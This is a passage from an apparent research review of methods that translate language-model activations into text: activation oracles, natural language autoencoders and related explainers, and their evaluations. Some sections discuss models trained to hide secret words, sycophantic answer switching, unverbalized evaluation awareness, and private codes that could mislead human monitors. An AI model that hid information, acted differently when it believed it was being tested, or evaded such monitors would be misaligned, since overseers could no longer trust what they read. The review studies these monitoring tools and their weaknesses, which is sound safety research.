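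| Attribute | Match with the facts the target learned | Match with the original facts |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 3% | 94% |
| Food | 3% | 17% |
| Drink | 0% | 3% |
| Music genre | 6% | 49% |
| Sport | 8% | 36% |
| Board game | 1% | 42% |

The explanations matched common associations with the names, not the new facts the target had learned. But the explainer may not have been the source of those associations. The target was also a Llama model, and its earlier training data included many real people with similar names. Its activations for "Mohammad Aziz" may still have encoded a link to Pakistan, which an explainer could have read from them.

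Patchscopes seemed to do somewhat better on the shuffled facts, scoring 24% for sports and 27% for board games. Li and colleagues suspected that the scoring rule inflated these results, because it accepted any correct answer among many attempts and there are few popular sports and board games to guess from. They asked a text-only model the same questions the same number of times, and it scored 19% on both under the same rule.

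### An explainer that knows more than the target

If the target never learned a fact, an explainer that states it can't have read it from the target's activations. Li and colleagues used this idea in a second experiment with 200 fantasy people and at most ten possible answers per attribute. They taught the explainer the facts about some of these people, then trained it with LatentQA. They paired it with a target that had learned the same kind of facts, and with an ordinary Llama that had learned none of them. In the table, "trained" refers to the LatentQA-trained explainer:

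| Attribute | Target has the facts: Patchscopes | Target has the facts: trained | Target has the facts: linear probe | Target lacks the facts: Patchscopes | Target lacks the facts: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Food | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Drink | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Music genre | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
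| Sport | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Board game | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

An explainer that reported only facts the target had would have scored zero in the last two columns, but both methods did about as well there as when the target had the facts. The columns may not cover the same people. The first three are for people the explainer had not learned about, while Li and colleagues describe the last two as a test with names it had learned.

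Some of the correct answers were probably guesses, since choosing at random among ten equally common answers would be right 10% of the time, and Patchscopes again had many attempts. But even a lucky guess came from the explainer's own knowledge, because the target had never encountered the invented answers. The experiment is therefore better evidence that explainers report their own knowledge as the target's than the shuffled version was.

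As in the Eiffel Tower example, the explainer may still have used the activation to identify the person, so it could pass a swapped-vector test.

The result also casts doubt on an advantage Ghandeharioun and colleagues reported for larger explainers. When the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna described activations from the 7-billion-parameter version, its descriptions of people and things were generally closer to Wikipedia's than the smaller model's descriptions of its own activations were. The larger model may be better at reading activations, but it probably also knows more about the subjects.

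Li and colleagues repeated the description test with the shuffled people at each of the first ten layers. An ordinary explainer was right 2% to 3% of the time when the target had learned the shuffled facts, and 1% to 3% when it had not. When the explainer had also learned them, accuracy rose to between 19% and 35%, but either model could have supplied the answer.

In another test, some information passed from the target to an explainer that lacked it. The source text listed a person's shuffled attributes and ended with "Their name is". An explainer that had learned only the original facts never produced the full name, but at the last two layers tested it got part of the name right 14% of the time. When the target had also learned only the original facts, the explainer never got any part right. Li and colleagues point out that the two models were closely related and that the target was already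 about to write the first name. Inserting its activation at the same late layer of the explainer was much like letting the target finish the sentence. A user could have done that to get the name, so the name was not privileged information.

### Whether the facts were in the activations

The zero on the fantasy version is hard to interpret because the facts may not have been in the activations the explainers received. Li and colleagues checked that the target had learned the facts by having it complete sentences such as "Gravos Brixuna is from". It was right between 50% and 92% of the time, depending on the attribute, while an untrained model scored zero. This shows that the facts were in the target's weights, but the explainers received activations from a different sentence, "My name is Gravos Brixuna". A model may recall someone's favourite drink only when the text calls for it. If the drink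 was missing from those activations, no explainer could have read it from them.

In the second experiment, Li and colleagues trained the linear probe on activations for 160 people and tested it on 40 others. The invented facts had no natural connection to the names, so the probe could beat guessing on new people only if the activations contained something about the facts. Its average accuracy was 25%, above the 10% expected from random choice among ten equally common answers. However, if some answers were more common than others, always choosing the most common one would also beat 10%. The probe's accuracy suggests that the activations contained some of the facts, at least in the second experiment, but is too low to show that they contained most of them.

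The fantasy version also requires more than access to the target's knowledge, because the explainer has to produce names it has never seen, such as "Zephyrball". The zero alone doesn't show whether the activation lacked the fact, the explainer couldn't decode an unfamiliar word, or the explainer relied on its own knowledge instead.

Li and colleagues used only models with about 8 billion parameters, and most of their tests were question-answering tasks. They don't claim that explainers can never reveal privileged information. They suggest that future tests use inputs to which the target and the explainer would respond differently. If the explainer gives the target's answer instead of its own when it receives the target's activations, it is probably using them. Karvonen and colleagues later reported that activation oracles could recover biographical facts that the target had learned in training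 but that weren't in the source text.

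## December 2025 to November 2026: activation oracles that answer from the question or from their own knowledge

Li and colleagues' trained explainer recovered almost none of the new facts that its target model had learned. In December 2025, Karvonen and colleagues released activation oracles. These explainers had far more varied training and recovered some such facts. By March 2026, Jakkli and colleagues had found tasks on which the oracles gave much the same answer whatever the activation, and questions that the oracles could answer without an activation. Other researchers have since changed the training, filtered out unreliable answers, and separated reading an activation from answering questions about it.

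### A million training examples

An activation oracle starts as a copy of the target model. Karvonen and colleagues leave the original weights fixed and train a small set of added ones, which takes about 10 hours on a single graphics processor for a model with 8 billion parameters. They use about a million examples of three kinds:

- 600,000 context predictions. The oracle receives one or more activations from a text and has to write the words just before or just after them.
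- 336,000 yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a film review is positive. The texts come from seven existing datasets.
- 64,000 questions from Pan and colleagues' LatentQA data. The target follows an instruction, for example to talk like a pirate, and the oracle has to describe how the target behaves.

An oracle can do well on much of this training without learning anything about the target's computation. The context predictions directly reward text inversion. Questions about whether a statement such as "The city of Paris is in Italy" is true reward an oracle that recovers the statement and checks it against its own knowledge. One of the seven datasets is SNLI, in which a model can often guess the label from the hypothesis alone. Karvonen and colleagues include the hypothesis in the question as text and supply only the premise through activations, so these 48,000 examples partly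 reward an oracle that ignores the activations. They tried to limit text inversion in the yes-or-no questions by supplying only one activation in two-thirds of them.

### Secret words and learned facts

The best evidence that oracles read activations comes from target models trained to conceal information. In the Taboo test, each of 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B has learned to give hints about one secret word, such as "moon", without ever writing it. Karvonen and colleagues prompted each copy to reveal its word, recorded its activations on that prompt, and asked an oracle for the word. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that inspects a model's internals.

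This test has a built-in control because all 20 copies read the same demands. Without activations, the oracle's input would be identical for every word, so it could be right at most one time in 20. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) point this out in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* and report that four oracles all exceeded 5%. The word is also absent from the prompt, so the oracle can't recover it by text inversion. An accuracy of 21% therefore shows that the oracle got information from the activations that the text did not contain.

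In another test, the target's prompt contains an instruction in base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits, and the target follows the instruction without revealing it. The oracle recovered 59% of these instructions, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that inspects internals. Prompting the target in the right way revealed the instructions more often than the oracle did.

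Karvonen and colleagues also rebuilt the shuffled version of PersonaQA with 100 invented people. Their oracles had never trained on activations from a model that had learned about these people. On open models, the oracles answered about 14% of the questions correctly, compared with about 5% for an untrained explainer. Because the facts contradict common associations with the names, an oracle that relied on those associations would usually be wrong. However, a trained oracle may also be better than an untrained explainer at naming popular sports and foods, and some of those guesses will be right by luck. Giving the oracle another person's activations would measure how much of the 14% comes from such guesses. An oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35%, but it did about equally well with every training mixture, so its score is not evidence that the added training data helped.

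In a final test, Karvonen and colleagues ran the same prompt through an original model and a version trained further on, for example, risky financial advice. They gave the oracle the difference between the two sets of activations, which removes most of the prompt's content. An AI agent that read the oracle's descriptions and questioned both models usually identified the topic of the added training. It scored about 2 out of 5, the same as it did with an existing method for comparing models.

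Even an oracle that reads the target's activations can add its own inferences. Anthropic, the AI company where several of the oracles' developers work, gives the example of a target that represents several facts about a user but hasn't inferred that the user is Irish. An oracle might draw that conclusion itself and report it as the target's belief. The answer might well be true of the user, but it would be false about the target. A swapped-vector test wouldn't catch this error, because the answer would still depend on the activation.

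### Tasks where the nearby text doesn't help

In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli and colleagues gave the released Qwen3 oracles three tasks that text inversion can't solve. The oracles performed at or near chance on all of them.

In one task, the target read an arithmetic problem, and the oracle had to predict the answer before the target wrote anything. The oracle produced "10" and "12" for every problem, whether the true answer was 138 or −8,369. An oracle that read the problem from the activations would have given different guesses for such different problems, even if the target hadn't yet worked out the answer. Jakkli and colleagues add that the correct answer may have ranked high among the oracle's possible answers, but they did not check this.

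Another task tested whether the oracle could detect sycophancy. In 10 cases, Qwen3 32B switched its answer from A to B when the prompt mentioned which one the user preferred, and its written reasoning defended B without mentioning the user. The oracle had to tell these from 10 ordinary cases. It reached an AUROC of 0.60, where guessing gives 0.5. With so few cases, the standard error is about 0.13, so the result is compatible with both guessing and a moderately useful oracle. A probe reached 0.77, but Jakkli and colleagues scored it on its training examples, so that figure is probably too high. When asked which answer Qwen3 32B was about to give, the oracle reached 0.55.

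The missing-information task is a swapped-vector test in which the words stay the same. Jakkli and colleagues wrote 25 problems in two versions, one complete and one lacking a necessary fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. They found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that occurred in the target's reasoning about both versions. An oracle that used only the words of the phrase would have to give the same answer for both versions, and the released oracle gave the same classification in 53 of the 54 cases. It also reported missing information for 59% of the phrases from complete problems. The test assumes that the target had detected the missing fact, since otherwise its activations might contain nothing for an oracle to report.

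Jakkli and colleagues asked the oracle to explain why a target model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific, and about 5% remained after they removed those that another model could give from the preceding text. They then changed an earlier step of the reasoning but kept the words at the recorded position the same. For example, in a check that 17 × 23 is 391, they replaced an algebraic identity with a test of the last digit. The oracle's answer changed to match, but "units digit" appeared immediately before the recorded words. Whenever the oracle correctly updated its answer, it repeated a keyword from that position.

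Many of the oracle's answers were hard to test because they were vague. An AI judge rated 49% of its answers to 77 questions as vague or generic. Such an answer can be true of many different activations.

### Facts that the oracle already knew

Qwen models have learned about subjects that the Chinese government censors, but they often give false answers about them or refuse to discuss them. Jakkli and colleagues hoped that an oracle could extract the concealed facts from the models' activations. They tested an oracle on prompts about Falun Gong, Tiananmen Square and the detention of Uyghurs, and it described what the model was leaving out.

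The oracle is also a Qwen model, however, so it learned the same facts as the target during their shared training. An ordinary copy of Qwen that read only the conversation did about as well as the oracle, and gave more detail on two of the three subjects. The oracle sometimes disclosed more when it was given no activation. Jakkli and colleagues think that training the oracle on questions about hidden instructions had weakened its tendency to censor. The oracle could therefore use facts from its own weights to report correctly what the target was concealing.

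Accuracy scores can't reveal this, because the facts are true and the target has learned them too. In Taboo, by contrast, only the target has learned which word is secret. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* recommends rerunning every evaluation of an oracle without activations, which would reveal answers that come entirely from the question and the oracle's own knowledge. This check would miss cases like the Eiffel Tower example, where the oracle needs the activation to identify the subject but then supplies the fact from its own knowledge.

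### Narrower tasks with some signal

The oracles did better on tasks closer to their training. Jakkli and colleagues asked the oracle for the words before and after a position in the target's reasoning. Its F1 score, a measure of overlap, was 45% for the preceding words and 38% for the following ones. A language model that saw only the words at that position scored 19.5% and 29.8%. This shows that the oracle used the activations, but it could score well on this task by recovering text.

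Jakkli and colleagues added a vector for the concept "pirate" to the target's activations. At a low strength, the target's text barely changed and a model that read it didn't detect the manipulation, but the oracle's answers already reflected the added concept, which they couldn't have drawn from the text. The experiment used only one concept, and a vector added from outside may be easier to detect than a state that the target produces by itself.

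Listing possible answers also seemed to help. Given four options for why the target was changing course, the oracle chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a model that saw only the words at that position. There were only 15 questions, so the difference is three correct answers.

### Blindness to one concept

An auditor who suspects that a model is hiding something might train an oracle on that model's own activations, expecting it to become a specialist. Bersia and Gaintseva found the opposite. They trained copies of Qwen3 8B to hide one of five words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book), then trained an oracle on activations from each copy, using Karvonen and colleagues' data. The effect was clearest when the target readily gave hints and its training contained no ordinary conversations:

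| Source of the oracle's training activations | Exact word recovered | Word or close associate recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 99% |
| Model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| Model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

A general decline would affect every word about equally. The fall from 94% to 71% may be such a decline, since it occurs even when the oracle's training involved a different word. The further fall to 35% affects only the word present throughout the oracle's training. Bersia and Gaintseva confirmed this with targets that hid both "leaf" and "moon". The oracle trained on the leaf model gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", and the oracle trained on the moon model did the reverse. Both oracles received activations from the same targets, so the difference must come from the oracles.

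The failing oracles often gave a wrong word with high confidence, even though a simple classifier could still detect the right word inside them. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the weights that training had added to layers 18 to 23, the probability of the right word rose again.

Bersia and Gaintseva do not identify the exact mechanism, but the training data may explain it. If every training activation contains a trace of "leaf" and the questions are about film reviews and neighbouring words, "leaf" is almost always a wrong answer. An oracle can lower its training loss by learning to discount the trace. Karvonen and colleagues avoid this by training their oracles on the original model, before it has a secret, but an auditor who has only the suspect model can't do that.

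Such a gap barely changes an average, as in the earlier example of texts about balloons. An oracle that recovers 19 words 71% of the time and the twentieth 35% of the time averages 69.2%, less than two points below an oracle without the blind spot. It would also do well on swapped-vector tests of the other 19 words. To find the gap, a tester has to report results separately for each concept and include the one the target may be hiding, but the auditor usually doesn't know which concept that is.

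The experiment covered five words and one model family, and the effect was smaller when targets refused to give hints. Some of the recorded replies contained clues, so part of the 94% may come from an oracle recovering a clue and solving it. Clue-solving would not explain why the same clues helped one oracle less than another.

### Better training and AObench

Bauer and colleagues suspected that the training data caused much of the vagueness and invention. LatentQA contains detailed questions about long instructions, and the activations given to the oracle may often lack the answers. When they do, the oracle can lower its loss only by guessing well or giving general answers.

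Bauer and colleagues built their replacement data from the target's own written reasoning. A language model split the reasoning in two and wrote a question about the later part. The question was meant to be hard to answer from the text of the earlier part but plausibly answerable from the target's activations on that text. Bauer and colleagues also took the context predictions from the target's own output, supplied activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, and doubled the strength at which the activations enter the oracle.

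To measure the effect they built AObench, a set of 11 tasks that includes Taboo and versions of Jakkli and colleagues' tests. Scores are adjusted so that chance performance counts as zero:

| Measure (higher is better) | Original training | All changes |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.244 | 0.435 |
| Hallucination score | 68.8% | 84.6% |
| Specificity of answers | 0.076 | 0.205 |

The new questions alone raised the overall score to 0.310, the largest single gain. The hallucination score averages four tasks: avoiding obviously wrong claims, naming the subject area, noticing missing information and predicting numbers. An oracle could therefore improve its score by predicting numbers better, without inventing fewer details. Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal and the gains in ease of use substantial.

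AObench also has a task like the missing-information test, in which the oracle receives activations for the same words from different contexts and should answer differently. Bauer and colleagues consider this task especially promising and report a significant improvement. They also tried rewarding oracles during further training for passing a swapped-vector test, which improved some results and worsened others.

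They also dispute the finding on sycophancy, attributing it largely to the original oracle's habit of answering "No", described earlier, because its AUROC on their version of the task was 0.83. But that habit can't fully explain Jakkli and colleagues' figure of 0.60, because that figure was also an AUROC, unless they computed it from the printed answers. The two groups used different examples, and a result from 20 cases could easily vary by chance.

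A second objection concerns how many activations the oracle receives. Asked to explain why a target model was about to change course, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. It matched an ordinary Qwen3 8B that read the whole text when it had about 20 activations, and did better with 50. This is evidence against pure text inversion, although the oracle had question-answering training that the ordinary model lacked.

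A fairer comparison would give a text-only model the same training. Bauer and colleagues did this once, early in the project, with a model that received all the text up to the relevant point and no activations. It performed about as well as the oracle. They do not consider the run strong evidence, but if the result held on every task, oracles would have no advantage for monitoring a model whose text is available. Oracles could still help locate information by showing that a particular activation contains it.

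### Confidence and agreement

Another approach is to filter out unreliable answers. Bauer and colleagues had the oracle answer each Taboo question 10 times, with some randomness in its word choice, and kept an answer only if at least 80% of the samples agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% on all items to 94.3% on those that passed the filter, but only 19.4% passed. Out of 1,000 items, the oracle would get 466 right without the filter. The filter would keep 194 answers, 183 of them correct, and discard about 280 correct answers.

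Torrielli and colleagues compared several measures of confidence on 6,000 Taboo questions per oracle. One was agreement among 20 samples. Another was a number from 0 to 100 that the oracle wrote when asked how confident it was. For a third, they gave the oracle no freedom to write. They computed the probability of each of the 20 possible secret words as the answer and chose the highest. In the table, the AUROC is the chance that a correct answer has a higher confidence than an incorrect one:

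| Oracle | Accuracy, free text | Accuracy, list of 20 words | AUROC, written number | AUROC, agreement | AUROC, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The written number was useless. Gemma 2's oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and Qwen3.6's was on average more confident when it was wrong.

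The list of 20 words at least roughly doubled the accuracy of the two weakest oracles. In free text, nearly all the wrong answers were words outside the list. The oracles wrote "secret", "password" or "yes", often copying a word from the question. In a third to a half of these failures, the right word was still the most probable of the 20. An oracle can therefore answer from the question even while the activation shifts its probabilities in the right direction, so a test based only on the printed text will underestimate how much the oracle uses the activation. However, an auditor looking for an unknown secret has no list of candidate words to choose from.

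Torrielli and colleagues also checked calibration, meaning whether answers given with 80% confidence, for example, are right 80% of the time. Confidence measured by agreement among samples was off by an average of 6 percentage points for Qwen3 8B and 18 for Gemma 2. Adjusting the randomness of the samples using five known secret words removed much of the error.

Agreement between an oracle's answers doesn't show that they depend on the input, since an oracle that wrote "10" for every arithmetic problem would agree with itself perfectly. Agreement works as a filter in Taboo because the oracle's correct answers happen to be more stable than its wrong ones. This may fail for an oracle with a strong habitual answer or a blind spot. To detect such a failure, a tester can check whether the answers that pass the filter differ between activations.

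### The order of the answer options

An oracle choosing between two options may favour one because of its position in the question. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for this in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained Qwen3.5 27B to put the sign § in its reply when it recognized that someone was testing it, and not to mention the test in its reasoning. They then gave an oracle activations from before the sign appeared, asked whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment, and repeated the question with the options reversed.

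Let s be the oracle's preference for "evaluation" over "deployment", measured as a difference in log-probability, and let b be a bonus for whichever option comes first. The two orders give s + b and s − b, which average to s. Averaging corrects the printed answer when b is the same in both orders. It has less effect on the AUROC, because adding the same b to every case leaves their ranking unchanged. Averaging can improve the AUROC only if b varies between activations.

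In this experiment, the best of 18 ways to score the oracle used a single order, with "deployment" first, rather than the average. Its median AUROC over four benchmarks was 0.632. Asked the same question, the model without oracle training scored 0.362. This gap overstates the oracle's advantage, because an AUROC below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed, and turning it around would give 0.638. When Donnelly and colleagues also picked the best of the 18 scores for the model without oracle training, it reached 0.580. They conclude that the oracle's training added little.

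On one of the four benchmarks, the text could also easily account for such a score. Every prompt started with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. The oracle scored 0.716 on this benchmark, its highest of the four.

### Writing the description before the question

An explainer can't take its answer from the question if it hasn't seen the question. Zhao and colleagues built a two-stage method, AVPO, on this principle:

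1. A model called the inverter receives an activation and writes out what it takes the source text to be. Its instruction is the same every time.
2. A separate language model receives this text and a question, and answers without access to the activation or the source text.

A person can read the intermediate text and see which claims came from the first stage. Zhao and colleagues first train the inverter to reproduce source texts of up to 64 tokens from the last token's activation. They then generate eight attempts for each activation and train the inverter to make the better ones more likely. They reward an attempt if the second model can use it to answer a general question and a detailed question about the source text, and if it contains the right names and numbers.

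On activations from Llama 3.1 8B, AVPO scored 0.624 on such questions. An activation oracle scored 0.423, LatentQA 0.475, and UAV, an earlier explainer from some of the same researchers, 0.492. However, the same model judged both the training attempts and the final test, so AVPO may partly have learned to produce answers that model scores highly.

Zhao and colleagues used a different judge for summaries of patients' medical notes, a kind of text on which the inverter had not trained:

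| Method | Patient's name correct | Name invented | Sex correct | Key finding correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 1% | 99% | 99% | 1% |
| LatentQA | 9% | 90% | 100% | 2% |
| UAV | 8% | 87% | 100% | 4% |
| AVPO before preference training | 0% | 6% | 96% | 11% |
| AVPO after preference training | 3% | 10% | 70% | 12% |
| Second-stage model with no text | 0% | 0% | 70% | 0% |

The explainers that saw the question almost always supplied a name, usually a false one, while AVPO mostly left the name out. Preference training had a drawback, though. The patient's sex was clearly recoverable from the activation, but after this training AVPO did no better on it than the question-only baseline in the last row, which had no access to the activation.

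The share of AVPO's outputs that were identical to those for other inputs stayed below 1%. This rules out an inverter that always writes the same sentence, but little else, because an inverter that samples its words at random will almost never write the same 40 words twice, even if it ignores the activation. The question scores are better evidence, because an inverter that ignored its input could not provide the right details for different texts. Repetition within a single output did increase. For the inverter that scored 0.624 on the Llama activations, the share of outputs in which at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats rose from 1.5% to 36.6%.

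AVPO removes the influence of the question only from the first stage. If the inverter writes "We met under the tower that Eiffel built" and the question asks for the city, the second model will still answer "Paris" from its own knowledge, regardless of what the target has learned. The method also makes text inversion the goal of training, since every reward compares the output with the source text. An inverter would get no reward for writing down a belief or plan absent from that text, and might be penalized for including a name that doesn't match.

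## May to October 2026: whether reconstructing the vector keeps explanations tied to it

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in May 2026. An NLA never receives a question, so it can't take its answer from one. Training rewards the explainer when a second model can rebuild the activation from the explanation alone. An explainer that ignored the activation could not earn this reward. Later studies confirmed that NLA explanations depend on the activation, but also found that the source text doesn't support most of the explanations' checkable claims.

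### Training an NLA

An NLA consists of two models that both start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer is the explainer, and it writes four or five short passages about an activation. The reconstructor keeps only the target's layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads the explanation, and a learned formula turns its own activation at the last token into a guess at the original one. Training has two stages:

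1. In the warm start, developers cut texts off at random points and record the target's activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 reads each shortened text and describes what a language model would be thinking about at that point. The verbalizer learns to write this summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.
2. In reinforcement learning, the verbalizer writes several explanations of each activation h. The reconstructor turns each explanation z into a vector ĥ(z). The reward is −‖h − ĥ(z)‖², so it is higher the closer the two vectors are. Training makes the better explanations more likely, and the reconstructor keeps learning from the same explanations.

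This reward doesn't require readable text. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers ended up writing garbled text even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore also use a KL penalty, which lowers the reward when the verbalizer's word choices move away from those it learned in the warm start.

They measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained:

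FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The gains slow down, with each doubling of the training steps adding roughly the same amount. For Gemma 3 27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 graphics processors.

### What a positive score rules out

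Suppose the verbalizer writes the same text for every activation. The reconstructor then always returns the same vector c, and its average error is

average of ‖h − c‖² = average of ‖h − h̄‖² + ‖c − h̄‖²

The last term is never negative, so the FVE can't exceed 0, and it reaches 0 only if c is the average activation. Varying the wording at random can't raise the FVE above 0, because the same calculation applies to each text separately. An FVE clearly above 0 on new activations therefore proves that the explanations depend on the activation. A reconstructor has only the explanation to work from, unlike the text decoders that suffered posterior collapse, which could predict each word of a sentence from the earlier ones.

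The score is an average over a particular set of activations, so a high value on varied web text doesn't show that an NLA captures small differences. Researchers tested this with a maths problem in which they varied only the price of a can of soup. For all three released NLAs they tried, the reconstructions were less accurate than the average activation across the versions, which put FVE below 0 on this set. The reconstructions for Gemma 3 27B still partly followed the changes in price, so a score below 0 doesn't prove that an NLA ignores its input.

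### Hidden codes

Two models that train together could develop a private code, for example by using the order of the passages to signal the topic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by rewriting explanations before the reconstructor read them. Shuffling the points, paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Cutting the explanation to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but this also removes information that a human reader could have used.

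These tests can detect a code that depends on the exact wording, but not one carried by the meaning. If the verbalizer consistently wrote "balloon" for "ferry", a French translation would preserve the error and the reconstructor could still interpret it. Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can rule this out. For any NLA, one could swap "ferry" and "balloon" in everything the verbalizer writes and have the reconstructor swap them back before reading. Every reconstruction and score would stay the same, but a human reader would get false information.

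Denamganaï also tested two released NLAs for private conventions by measuring how well a reconstructor could use their explanations to tell true descriptions of a conversation from false ones. For Qwen2.5 7B, a reconstructor that had never trained with the verbalizer did no worse than one that had. For Gemma 3 12B, the reconstructor trained with the verbalizer did better in some tests, which suggests that the two had developed some private conventions.

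### True and false claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to split explanations from their Opus 4.6 NLA into claims and check them against the source text. The text supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% about named people or things, and 24% about finer details. The false claims were usually related to the text's subject. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a real chronicle that the text didn't mention.

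They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, and deleting false but related claims worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. The results for individual texts were too noisy to identify which claims were false.

When they explained each of the last ten tokens of a text, claims that appeared at several tokens were more likely to be true. They therefore recommend reading explanations for themes and repeated claims. Repetition is not independent confirmation, though, and a wrong guess can also recur, because neighbouring activations hold much of the same information and the same verbalizer describes them all.

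### Steering with edited explanations

If an explanation describes something the target model uses, editing it should make it possible to change the target's behaviour in a predictable way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". At the line break, the explanation suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the target's activation:

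h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖, where Δ = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original)

The number α sets the strength of the change. About half the time, the method worked and the model ended the line on "mouse" or "house".

Adding a vector built from the word "mouse" might just make that word more likely, so a second experiment used an edit that did not mention the desired output. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt promised a reward for even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered the model with the difference between the vectors built from the original and edited versions. Odd answers became much more common, and a random vector had less effect. The behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not appear in the public version of the model.

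These experiments are better evidence about the reconstructor than about the verbalizer. They show that the reconstructor can turn an English edit into a vector with the intended effect. But a person could have written both versions of the text without running the verbalizer.

### An NLA trained on false statements

The verbalizer learns its style from Claude's summaries, so it might also inherit their errors. Researchers tested this on Qwen2.5 7B by changing the summaries. In one experiment, every summary ended with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence from all explanations within the first 100 of its 780 steps. The reward favored removing it because explanations were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space without helping the reconstructor.

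It did not eliminate false text. In another experiment, Claude wrote statements that were related to the text but deliberately false. For a notice about a workshop on Latin American textile art, it wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. Claude Opus 4.8 later judged how many of the verbalizer's claims were plausible, meaning true of the source text:

| Measure | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
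|---|---|---|
| FVE when the reconstructor read Claude's texts | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started on false summaries reconstructed activations almost as well as the ordinary one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Denamganaï cites this result as evidence that an NLA can reconstruct activations well even when its explanations are false.

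Part of the reason may be that the last word of a text matters a lot for reconstruction, and Claude usually quoted it correctly even when told to write falsehoods. An NLA whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. False statements can also carry information if they vary consistently with the text. If a verbalizer mentioned Portuguese fishing villages whenever it received an activation from a text on Latin American crafts, the reconstructor could learn what the phrase stood for.

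The experiments used one small model and 20,000 documents. The Opus 4.6 NLA made far more supported claims even though its FVE was only 0.61, so the low rates here may not apply to larger models. The comparison also shows that FVE does not reliably indicate which of two NLAs is more truthful.

### Useful explanations with unsupported claims

In September 2026, Lek and colleagues measured usefulness and support separately. To measure usefulness, they gave a language model an explanation without its source text and had it choose the true continuation of the text from ten candidates. To measure support, another judge split the explanation into claims and compared each one with the source text. They left out predictions about later text and claims about the target's hidden computation, because the source text can't settle those. For four NLAs that Anthropic had released, the results were:

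| Target model | True continuation chosen | Claims without support | Share of the explanation's tokens in such claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98.0% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96.6% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.2% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.0% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

A reader can thus pick the right continuation almost every time from an explanation whose claims are mostly unsupported. Choosing among ten continuations takes at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information. If the other nine are about different subjects, the explanation only needs to get the theme right.

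Lek and colleagues' comparison of closely related texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", is more demanding. A reader model answers a question that has a different answer for each text, such as who lent the book. If y is the right answer, the hard-negative separation is

log [ p(y | matching explanation) / p(y | explanation of the related text) ]

Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs for three open models with the original method. Within a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, the separation rose from 0.6–1.1 nats after the warm start to 1.2–2.4 nats, which shows that the explanations had come to contain more than the general theme. The separation can be converted to a probability because both texts in a pair share the same question and the same two answers. If the reader gives the right answer a probability of p with either text's own explanation, it gives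 that answer a probability of 1 − p with the other text's explanation, and the separation is log(p/(1 − p)). A separation of 0.6 nats corresponds to a p of 65%, and 2.4 nats to 92%.

Most of the rise came from the wrong explanation making the reader worse, not from the right explanation making it better. This is partly because the reader gives each answer a probability of one half without an explanation. The right explanation can therefore raise the log probability of the correct answer by at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, while a wrong one can lower it without limit. If the right explanation raises the correct answer's probability to 0.8 and the wrong one lowers it to 0.2, the benefit is log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 nats and the harm is log(0.5/0.2) = 0.92 nats.

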